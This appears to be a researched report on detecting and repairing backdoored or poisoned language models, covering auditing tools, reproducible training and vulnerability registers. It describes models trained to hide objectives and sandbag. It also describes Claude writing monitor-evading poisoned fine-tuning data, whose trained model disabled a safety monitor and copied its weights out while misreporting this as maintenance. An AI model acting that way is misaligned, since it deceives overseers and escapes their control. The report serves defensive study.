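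Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced a larger version in *Introspection Adapters*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows programme, which funds outside researchers. They trained an adapter on hundreds of altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B with a much wider range of behaviours, and added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying habits, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests, and have been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the habit 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and passed if any of them was right, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to follow up all ten.

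The adapter often reports behaviour that isn't there. On a model with none of the habits it was trained to report, it tends to describe one anyway, especially if the model is the original, unaltered one. Shenoy and colleagues measured this for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They used two sandbagging models from a 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors correctly classified only one model in five. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33 per cent of its answers about these two models and falsely reported it in 15.8 per cent of its answers about comparable models that did not sandbag.

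Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), at Google DeepMind, found in *WaXup* that Goel and colleagues' method was fragile because the adapter quickly memorises the altered copies it trains on. They made more training material by averaging the weights of two altered copies, which gives a third with some of each one's behaviour. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 points, a relative gain of 31 per cent. These figures imply a rise from about 15 to about 20 per cent, so about four answers in five were still wrong. This measure scores single answers, so it is stricter than the one Shenoy and colleagues used, which allows ten guesses.

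Each adapter works for only one base model, and training it takes hundreds of altered copies of that model, but using it afterwards takes little compute. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use an adapter to certify other people's fine-tuned versions while keeping the adapter private. Users would then have to trust the certifier instead of whoever made the fine-tuned version.

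### AI models that read weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, edit and write the weights of small networks without special training. One of these networks, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeats itself on mathematics problems until it runs out of space. Astra traced the fault to one direction in two layers and removed it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

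Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent with an entirely different edit. Claude made token choice more random and adjusted the scores of two tokens, the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. When Kundu applied only the first change, the score rose to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent, about a third of the full gain.

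Outsiders can understand these weight patches. Takehi's group and Kundu, neither of whom made the original model, identified the weights they changed and explained why, and other people can test the explanations by undoing part of a patch. Still, the model is tiny, and they were explaining their own edits, which is easier than explaining somebody else's. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding.

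A change that somebody else made is harder to read. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text and did not let it run code. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

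Goworek and colleagues also showed what a decompiler for weights would look like. Two AI models independently translated a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout into Python programs, which made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra had built the network like a program, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. On networks that had learned new games by ordinary training, Astra could tell where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

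A fluent description of a model can also be a guess. Kundu asked Claude what language each of three small text models had been trained on. Claude answered English in all 15 runs, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. On a different task, Claude correctly identified the more flattering of two fine-tuned models from their weights in all six attempts, while Astra had failed in all four.

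Liu and Yang found that running the network mattered more than seeing its weights. They planted hidden relationships in medical prediction networks with up to 38,401 weights. Without tools, Astra became unreliable at 3,457 weights. When it could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It did as well when it could see only the network's predictions. These networks have at most 20 inputs, so a tester can vary each one systematically, which nobody can do with the prompts to a language model.

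### Anthropic's auditing game

Most of these researchers knew what they had planted. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic arranged a blind test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek the approval of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. To do so, they taught it 52 made-up facts about what reward models like, such as recipes with chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to hide what it was doing.

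Four teams who knew none of this had to find the hidden objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using a mixture of prompting, data searches and analysis of the model's internal features. The fourth could only prompt the model, as a customer would, and failed.

The result suggests that a downstream user, who usually has no training data, is worse off than the winning teams. It does not show how much worse, because the losing team lacked the model's weights as well as the training data. The training data was especially informative here because it contained documents that stated the made-up facts outright. However, as Goel and colleagues point out, no team had the model from before the alteration, so none could compare two versions.

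Later work on a public replica, built on Llama 3.3 70B, was done under conditions closer to a downstream user's. Kocher and colleagues compared the replica's scores with the original Llama's, without using the training data, and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 facts. "Chocolate" was near the top, along with the programming language Kotlin and several chemical elements. On Spanish text, the comparison turned up names of colours, which matched a fact about answers in Spanish. However, the researchers had the list of facts to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list could use "chocolate" and "Kotlin" as starting points for questions, but wouldn't know what the model does with either.

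With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, the replica described 16 of the 52 behaviours when questioned, compared with 2 without it. None of its answers mentioned that it was trying to please reward models. Outsiders with the weights could therefore find many of the behaviours but not their cause, which they could have learned from the training documents.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal a problem either. Shenoy and colleagues also examined nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a reader might have seen nothing wrong with them. For seven of the nine models, the adapter revealed at least once that the model had stopped refusing, but it did not reveal the code. Boëlle and colleagues warn that an AI model that edits weights directly may leave no training data to inspect.

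### Evaluators inside companies

Most companies keep secret the kind of data that helped the winning teams. An outside evaluator working within the company could examine it on the public's behalf.

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests included deception and hacking. A team that can only prompt the model is in much the same position as the team that lost the auditing game. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had more information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that the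 public can't see.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

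Such an evaluator could check a repair far more thoroughly than a downstream user can. If a company said it had removed 250 poisoned documents and retrained the model, the evaluator could look for them in the old data, confirm they were missing from the new data, and try the trigger on both models. The public would get the conclusion and perhaps some of the evidence.

In its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. A company has a better reason to keep details of a security fix secret, at least until most users have updated. But readers can't judge whether a redaction protects users or the company, so they have to rely on the evaluator to object.

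These arrangements are also voluntary and cover few models that people can download. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and OpenAI runs its main products on its own computers, although it has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Most of the repairs described so far were for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which neither agreement covers.

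## Retraining from published data and proving it was done

Some developers publish material that an evaluator would otherwise have to enter a company to see. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research group, does this for its Olmo language models. Anyone who can afford it can repair such a model in the way Zhou's argument favoured, by removing the bad documents from the data and training again. They then have to convince everyone else that the new weights came from the corrected data.

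### What Ai2 publishes and what a run costs

With *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 released the data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) of its second generation of models. The next generation, Olmo 3, includes models with 7 and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage of training, from 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text to the examples that turn the resulting model into an assistant. The release also includes the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which Ai2 chose the pretraining mix, so a repairer who deletes documents can choose replacements from it.

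Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This excludes the experiments Ai2 ran on smaller models to produce the recipe, but a repairer could reuse that recipe. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight model works out at about $430,000, based on Ai2's training speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each processor.

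A repairer may not need to repeat the whole run. The base model took about 47 of the 56 days and the later stages took nine, so fixing a flaw in the assistant examples would take at most nine days. Ai2 spent part of those nine days comparing settings, which a repairer could skip.

A flaw in the pretraining text is much more expensive to fix, even though Ai2 publishes its checkpoints. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average within the first half per cent of the run, so hardly any checkpoint is free of them. Restarting from a checkpoint a third of the way through might still work, because the model would have been trained on only about 83 of them, and 100 did not create a backdoor in Anthropic's experiment. But nobody has tested this on Olmo, and it would save only a third of the pretraining.

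No outsider appears to have repeated a full Olmo 3 run, and few people have a reason to spend $2.75 million on a model they can download. Outsiders have rerun parts of other open models' training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the full paper on the 250-document experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia from its halfway point. They could do this because Pythia's makers had published the code, the checkpoints and the optimizer state, the running record used to decide how far to move each weight during training.

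There is some evidence that editing pretraining data changes how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on several models of 6.9 billion weights trained with different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them, so a correction to pretraining data can outlast the rest of the training. However, these are broad tendencies, and a backdoor depends on particular documents.

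The llm.c project took 20 minutes to train the small GPT-2 that Pappacoda mentioned, though the slides do not list the hardware. A distributor could retrain a model that small after every correction, much as it recompiles an ordinary program after every patch.

The old training program may no longer run, as happened with gnubg. In *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft*, Gard told Debian about a model whose makers had published complete training code more than five years earlier, for frameworks that were now hard to install. Gard got it working with some effort, and asked whether code that runs only on a five-year-old virtual machine still counts as complete.

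### Why two honest runs differ

Distributors of ordinary software can avoid trusting whoever compiled it by having several of them compile the same source code on their own machines and check that the resulting files have the same hash. In *Bits from /me*, the 2019 thread about Zhou's draft policy, Andy Simpkins wanted a similar test for models. Simpkins argued that if Debian could not reproduce a model's results from its data, nobody could verify that the trainer had used that data, and Debian should class the model as ToxicCandy. Another developer replied that if Debian had done the training itself, it could be confident in the model anyway. That is true for Debian, but its users would then be trusting Debian instead of the original author.

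The hash test fails for nearly all models because two honest runs on the same data produce different weights. The main cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

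Processors round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Training consists largely of such sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in one last digit spreads through the whole model.

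Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, list several other causes:

- Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 the first way and 0 the second.
- Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, and Nvidia's normally keep them.
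- The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of processor.
- Changing the number of processors usually changes the order in which the model sees its training data.

The common software frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

Someone who retrains Olmo 3 and gets a different hash can't tell whether the difference came from rounding or from a few hundred undisclosed documents.

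### Re-running the training to check it

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues devised. The trainer saves checkpoints, a list of the examples used between each one and the next, and the optimizer state. A verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and rejects the record if the result is too far from the saved second checkpoint.

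The threshold for "too far" has to allow for rounding. Donaghy and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide within that allowance, since a handful of examples may be enough to create a backdoor. The verifier also can't check every segment without repeating the whole run. Commercial developers may not want to hand over the record, because it contains the weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed two further checks. In the first, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, which guards against the attack in the 2022 proof, where the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. In the second, a verifier can test whether a particular example was part of a training segment, because a model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. The checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on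 proof-of-learning. However, the second check needs an example to test, and a verifier does not have the documents that a dishonest trainer left off the list.

An auditor can check a training run exactly by repeating it, if both runs do their arithmetic in the same order. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the run and compares its checkpoints with the trainer's. If the final weights differ, the two parties repeatedly halve the range of steps to find where the runs first disagree. For a run of 80,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons. A judge with little computing power then repeats only the disputed part. The method fails if rounding makes the two runs drift apart. *Verde* (2025) describes a similar procedure that narrows a dispute to one step and then to one operation within that step. It also introduces RepOps, a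 software library that gives identical results on different hardware.

Gensyn used the RepOps library to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order, never combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation, and sets extremely small numbers to zero on every processor because Apple's processors do. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number of processors doesn't affect the result. The training data also has a fixed order.

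The company published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state after each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer, doing the work of all 48 processors one after another, and compare the resulting hash with the published one. Any undisclosed training example would change the hash.

Repeating the whole run alone is impractical for most people. One H100 processed roughly 5,000 tokens per second with this software, so a typical step would take it about a quarter of an hour and the full run two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Together the volunteers must check nearly every step, because an attacker who swaps in altered weights once, between two steps, leaves only one wrong transition. Auditors who check a random 1 per cent of the steps have a 1 per cent chance of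 finding it.

The method also slows training: RepOps was about 5 times slower than a well-tuned version of PyTorch, the usual framework, on the full cluster and 6.8 times slower on a single machine. *Verde* had called the library's overhead moderate. Gensyn trained with 8-bit numbers in most of the model because the gap would have been wider at the usual 16-bit precision. If training cost 5 times as much, the Olmo 3 run would come to nearly $14 million.

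Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for its 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, partly because of the slowdown, and Open-1B did worse on most standard tests. Gensyn's report does not mention an audit by anyone outside the company. The run stopped and resumed several times, and the closest thing to an audit was the team's own comparison of hashes for the steps it had to repeat. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary. If its source code is closed, an auditor has to trust software written by the company under audit.

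### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these checks require the verifier to have the training data. A company that can't publish its data, for example because it contains medical records, would need another way to prove that it had retrained without the bad documents. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here would be that a particular training program, run on a particular hidden dataset, produced these weights.

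Proofs of training exist only for very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Early practical versions handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A later system, Kaizen, can prove the training of VGG-11, an image classifier, but takes about 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, and the steps of a language model are far larger. For an image classifier trained on a small set of pictures, it took on the order of 100 hours to certify that training had protected the privacy of the data. Liang and colleagues consider proofs of a full training run impractical for large language models with current techniques.

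Their own system avoids the problem by instead proving how the model scores on test text. The trainer first fixes the weights by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them, which works like a sealed envelope. The auditor then chooses the text, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on it. Because the auditor chooses after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to the test.

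| What the method checks | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every training step, by re-running it | Open-1B, 1.61 billion weights | Training about 5 times slower, plus the audit |
| Every training step, with a zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | VGG-11, a small image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| The finished model's score on a test, with a zero-knowledge proof (Liang and colleagues) | Language models of up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the largest, for the operations measured |

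zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the proof does not depend on the training data or on how the trainer got the weights. A company could use it to show that a closed model now refuses a list of known bad prompts. It would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test. Users of an open-weight model can run the test themselves.

To keep the proof fast, the trainer proves the result for a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. A score for that copy may not hold for the original, which matters especially for repairs because rounding can undo them. Rounding to 8 bits brought back the censorship that Perplexity had removed from a DeepSeek model.

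### Poisoned documents in public data

When a trainer publishes everything and volunteers verify every step, they show that the published data produced the model. If 250 of the documents are poisoned, the model will still pass the audit with the backdoor in it. Open-1B's data consists of 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the quality filters that the makers of those collections had already applied.

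Souly and colleagues give good reason to think that a poisoner would not need much access. They planted a backdoor with 250 documents, whether the model trained on 6 billion or 260 billion tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in all. An attacker could also use a published list of training sources to decide where to place such documents. The paper cites an estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, the dataset Ai2 built for its first OLMo. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model.

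The same was true of fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that follows. It also covered only simple behaviours, which were producing gibberish and switching from English to German in pretraining, and complying with harmful requests in fine-tuning. In the German case, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

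Published training data is most useful once somebody knows what to look for. If Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger from an Olmo model, anyone can search the training data for that string, find the poisoned documents, and see what they train the model to do and where they came from. Outsiders can't do this with an ordinary open-weight model because its training data isn't public. But the search only works if the trigger is distinctive. Filters can easily catch documents that end in gibberish, and an attacker can write poisoned documents that look much more normal.

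### Data that passes screening

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how normal harmful data can look. Researchers at Anthropic told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would deceive people or resist their oversight. The data had to get past a monitor similar to the one Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against the test monitor.

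According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each set had up to 5,000 examples, and the researchers rejected any set in which the monitor flagged more than 10 per cent of the examples or more than 100 in total. They then tested the fine-tuned model to see whether it sabotaged a monitoring system, blamed a colleague, tried to preserve itself or put faults in a program.

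Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. One set consisted of questions and answers about a school of beekeeping that interferes with the hive as little as possible. The model trained on it called a safety monitor a device for policing thought and said it would not switch the monitor on. In another set, a veteran wrestler taught a beginner never to admit that the matches are scripted, and the resulting model dodged questions about what it was. The highest-scoring set, "Quiet Levers", contained monologues by people with ordinary jobs, such as a cinema projectionist, who control small details that nobody notices. A model trained on it copied its own weights to an outside server during a test and reported only routine maintenance.

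In each of these examples, the assistant answered the request properly, and the harm came from the pattern across thousands of them. This is a serious problem for repairs that delete bad documents, because no single document is bad. Even a reader with the whole dataset would probably approve it.

The test favoured the attacker because Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to make its examples look like real training data. An outsider poisoning a web page would have neither advantage, and Anthropic uses other defences besides the monitor. A company that buys its fine-tuning data from a supplier is more exposed, because the supplier writes whole sets of examples rather than a few documents.

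### Clean data that strengthens the poison

One could test such data by training a small model on each suspect set alone and seeing how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* why this can fail. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the examples contained no German. A model can pick up another's habits even from data like this if both started from the same weights.

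A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. Another copy was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, which the model had written without the German instruction for people with other names or none. It answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training did not cause the change.

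Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell whether the German habit belongs to the task of continuing lists or to the name Michael, since the two always occur together. It attributes the habit to the task, which is the easier association to learn. The clean lists show that the task goes with ordinary behaviour, and this leaves the name. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that the new model picks up is

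L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 0.76. This is close to the measured 72 per cent, but it isn't strong evidence for the formula, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to fit. The formula also can't explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

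The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again with Michael as the trigger, it rarely behaved like someone from the nineteenth century. Adding modern bird names under other users' names raised the rate of this behaviour to 72 per cent. The researchers also used examples of a model cheating on the scoring of its tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing. Trained on these alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7 per cent of the time, little more than the untrained model's 4.3 per cent. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and normal answers the rest, the rate was 15.7 per cent.

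Partly cleaning a poisoned dataset can create a backdoor. When all 30,000 number lists in a dataset were poisoned, the model never answered in German, but when 30 per cent were, it did so 58.7 per cent of the time. Someone who replaced 70 per cent of the poisoned lists with clean ones would therefore have created a working backdoor. Removing nearly all of them would have been safe, since the model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn to answer in German.

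Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, and the two results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents put the gibberish directly after the trigger, so the link between them was unambiguous. Clarke and colleagues' experiments are also smaller. Apart from a tiny image classifier, they covered only fine-tuning, on two open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether clean text can strengthen poison during the pretraining of a model like Olmo.

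Removing the names from every example, poisoned and clean, stopped the German answers in all nine versions of the experiment. A repairer who does not know which source is poisoned could therefore remove or standardise whatever distinguishes one data source from another, such as a template or a tag. Clarke and colleagues suggest this defence but have not tested it on data where the trigger is unknown.

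## Vulnerability registers and the law: who tells users and who must supply a fix

Someone who finds the poisoned documents, cleans the data and retrains a model still has to tell the people running the old version. Users of ordinary software learn about flaws largely through a public register. Zhou complained in Rationale 4 that AI models do not yet have one.

### How a software flaw gets from report to patch

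The register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone who writes about the flaw or scans for it can refer to the same thing. About 480 organisations assign the numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), and many are software makers that number flaws in their own products. The register gained 48,171 entries in 2025. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, expects about 70,000 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

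One of the 2026 entries concerns vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. Before loading part of a model, vLLM made a security check using an "assert" statement, which Python skips in its optimised mode. An attacker could run their own code on a server in that mode by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face that the server then loaded. According to *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), GitHub submitted the entry on 22 June. Two days later NIST, which adds detail to CVE entries in the NVD, recorded that the flaw affected every version before 0.22.0. An administrator can compare that number with the installed version and upgrade, and a programmer can read the changed lines of code to see what the upgrade does.

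A vendor can't keep a public flaw out of the register by ignoring it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation responsible for the product usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, has somebody else assign the number. The rules don't require anyone to fix the flaw, and organisations should assign a number whether or not a fix exists.

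### NVIDIA's case against entries for models

The vLLM entry names the program rather than the malicious model that carried the attack. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and the software that runs them, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that entries should nearly always name the software. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, it argues, a model that answers a cleverly worded prompt is working normally, and the application should have controlled who could ask what.

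NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model in a suggested entry has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Any model that people can query freely is open to jailbreaks and to attempts to extract its training data, so an entry for each model would only repeat what is already known.

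The second question is good, but NVIDIA answers it too quickly. Some models are weaker than others. In NIST's test of a common jailbreak, DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with malicious requests far more often than US reference models. A user who learned this could switch to another model, which is a remedy, though not a patch. The database comparison also assumes that the design is sound and only the surroundings are at fault. But the maintainers of CWE, a companion list of types of weakness, describe most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. Their note to *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* also agrees with NVIDIA that many reported AI flaws turn out to be ordinary software mistakes.

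NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that somebody has deliberately poisoned, because the backdoor belongs to a particular file and other people can reproduce it. Even here, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and files came from are often the better tool. But a provenance signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before its author signed it, so users might find out only through a public warning.

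### What the current rules allow

The CVE Program and its AI working group have been trying since 2024 to settle what it means for a model to have a vulnerability. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop record that CVE numbers are not for poor answers from a language model, and that a model which writes both safe and unsafe code might need statistical tests. A model that breaks an explicit or implicit security policy could qualify, but a breach is hard to show because model makers are rarely specific about what their models will not produce.

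In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on when to assign CVE numbers. By October the working group had drafted a playbook on problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in text that a model reads. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions.

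Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, an organisation that assigns vulnerability numbers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the number. The general definition of a vulnerability covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, which is broad enough to include a backdoor. From their wording, other rules appear to exclude many of the flaws in models.

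| Flaw in the weights | Relevant CVE rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor that poisoned web pages planted without the author's knowledge | The general definition | A strong case for a number |
| A backdoor that an attacker added to a copy of a sound model | A product that somebody has modified to become malicious may count | Possible |
| A model that its maker built as malware | General-purpose malicious code must not count | No number |
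| A backdoor that researchers planted for a study | Deliberate flaws for education or research must not count | No number |
| A jailbreak | Getting past an inherently imperfect defence should not count, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective | Usually no number |

The rule about research excludes nearly every backdoor that researchers have studied in detail, including those of ProjectDiscovery, Mada and Anthropic. This partly explains why the register lists so few models. The rule about jailbreaks depends on judgement, because someone could argue that safety training as weak as DeepSeek's is fundamentally ineffective.

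There is no clear case of a CVE entry for a model's weights alone, although one could easily be missed among so many entries. The closest examples, like the vLLM entry, are for flaws in software. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in model-loading software that lets an attacker run code through a setting in a model's configuration file, even when the user has explicitly forbidden this.

Few CVE entries concern AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that around 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, had to do with AI. Two-thirds of those were conventional flaws in AI software, and the rest, some 670, involved attacks such as manipulated inputs. The agents may have misjudged some entries, but only a large error would change the overall finding. Informal discussions of security are far more common. *Securing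 the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1 per cent had a CVE number. Many of them may concern the same flaw or no real flaw, so the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest.

### A separate channel for AI flaws

Some researchers think that CVE is the wrong place for flaws in models. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) presents CVE as a system for static flaws in code and calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) argue that a report about a model, unlike one about code, has to be statistically valid. While the vLLM check either runs or doesn't, a jailbreak works on some share of attempts, so somebody has to decide what share counts as a flaw and what share counts as fixed. Llama-2-7B with the policy patch had very different toxic rates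 in different tests, and an entry with a single "fixed" version would hide that.

A small separate register, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), already exists. It had 40 public vulnerability entries from 2022 and 2023 when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) described it. AVID also publishes numbered reports. In one recent stretch of its list, most reports repeat CVE entries for ordinary software, but one from February 2026 records a jailbreak that is disguised as an urgent health inquiry and works on several models. A jailbreak can therefore have a public number, but the usual vulnerability scanners don't check for that number.

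Vendors also take reports directly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' disclosure policies and found that where the policies mentioned data poisoning, model extraction and similar attacks on models, vendors accepted them more than 80 per cent of the time. So a vendor may well accept a report of a poisoned model that has no entry in the public register.

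In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms, because the companies rarely pass reports to one another. The researchers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to avoid this repetition.

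The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The form then produces a file that other software can read, which the reporter can download or send to selected developers, security agencies and databases. Several of these, including CERT (a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software fixes), MITRE and Hugging Face, worked with the researchers on the design.

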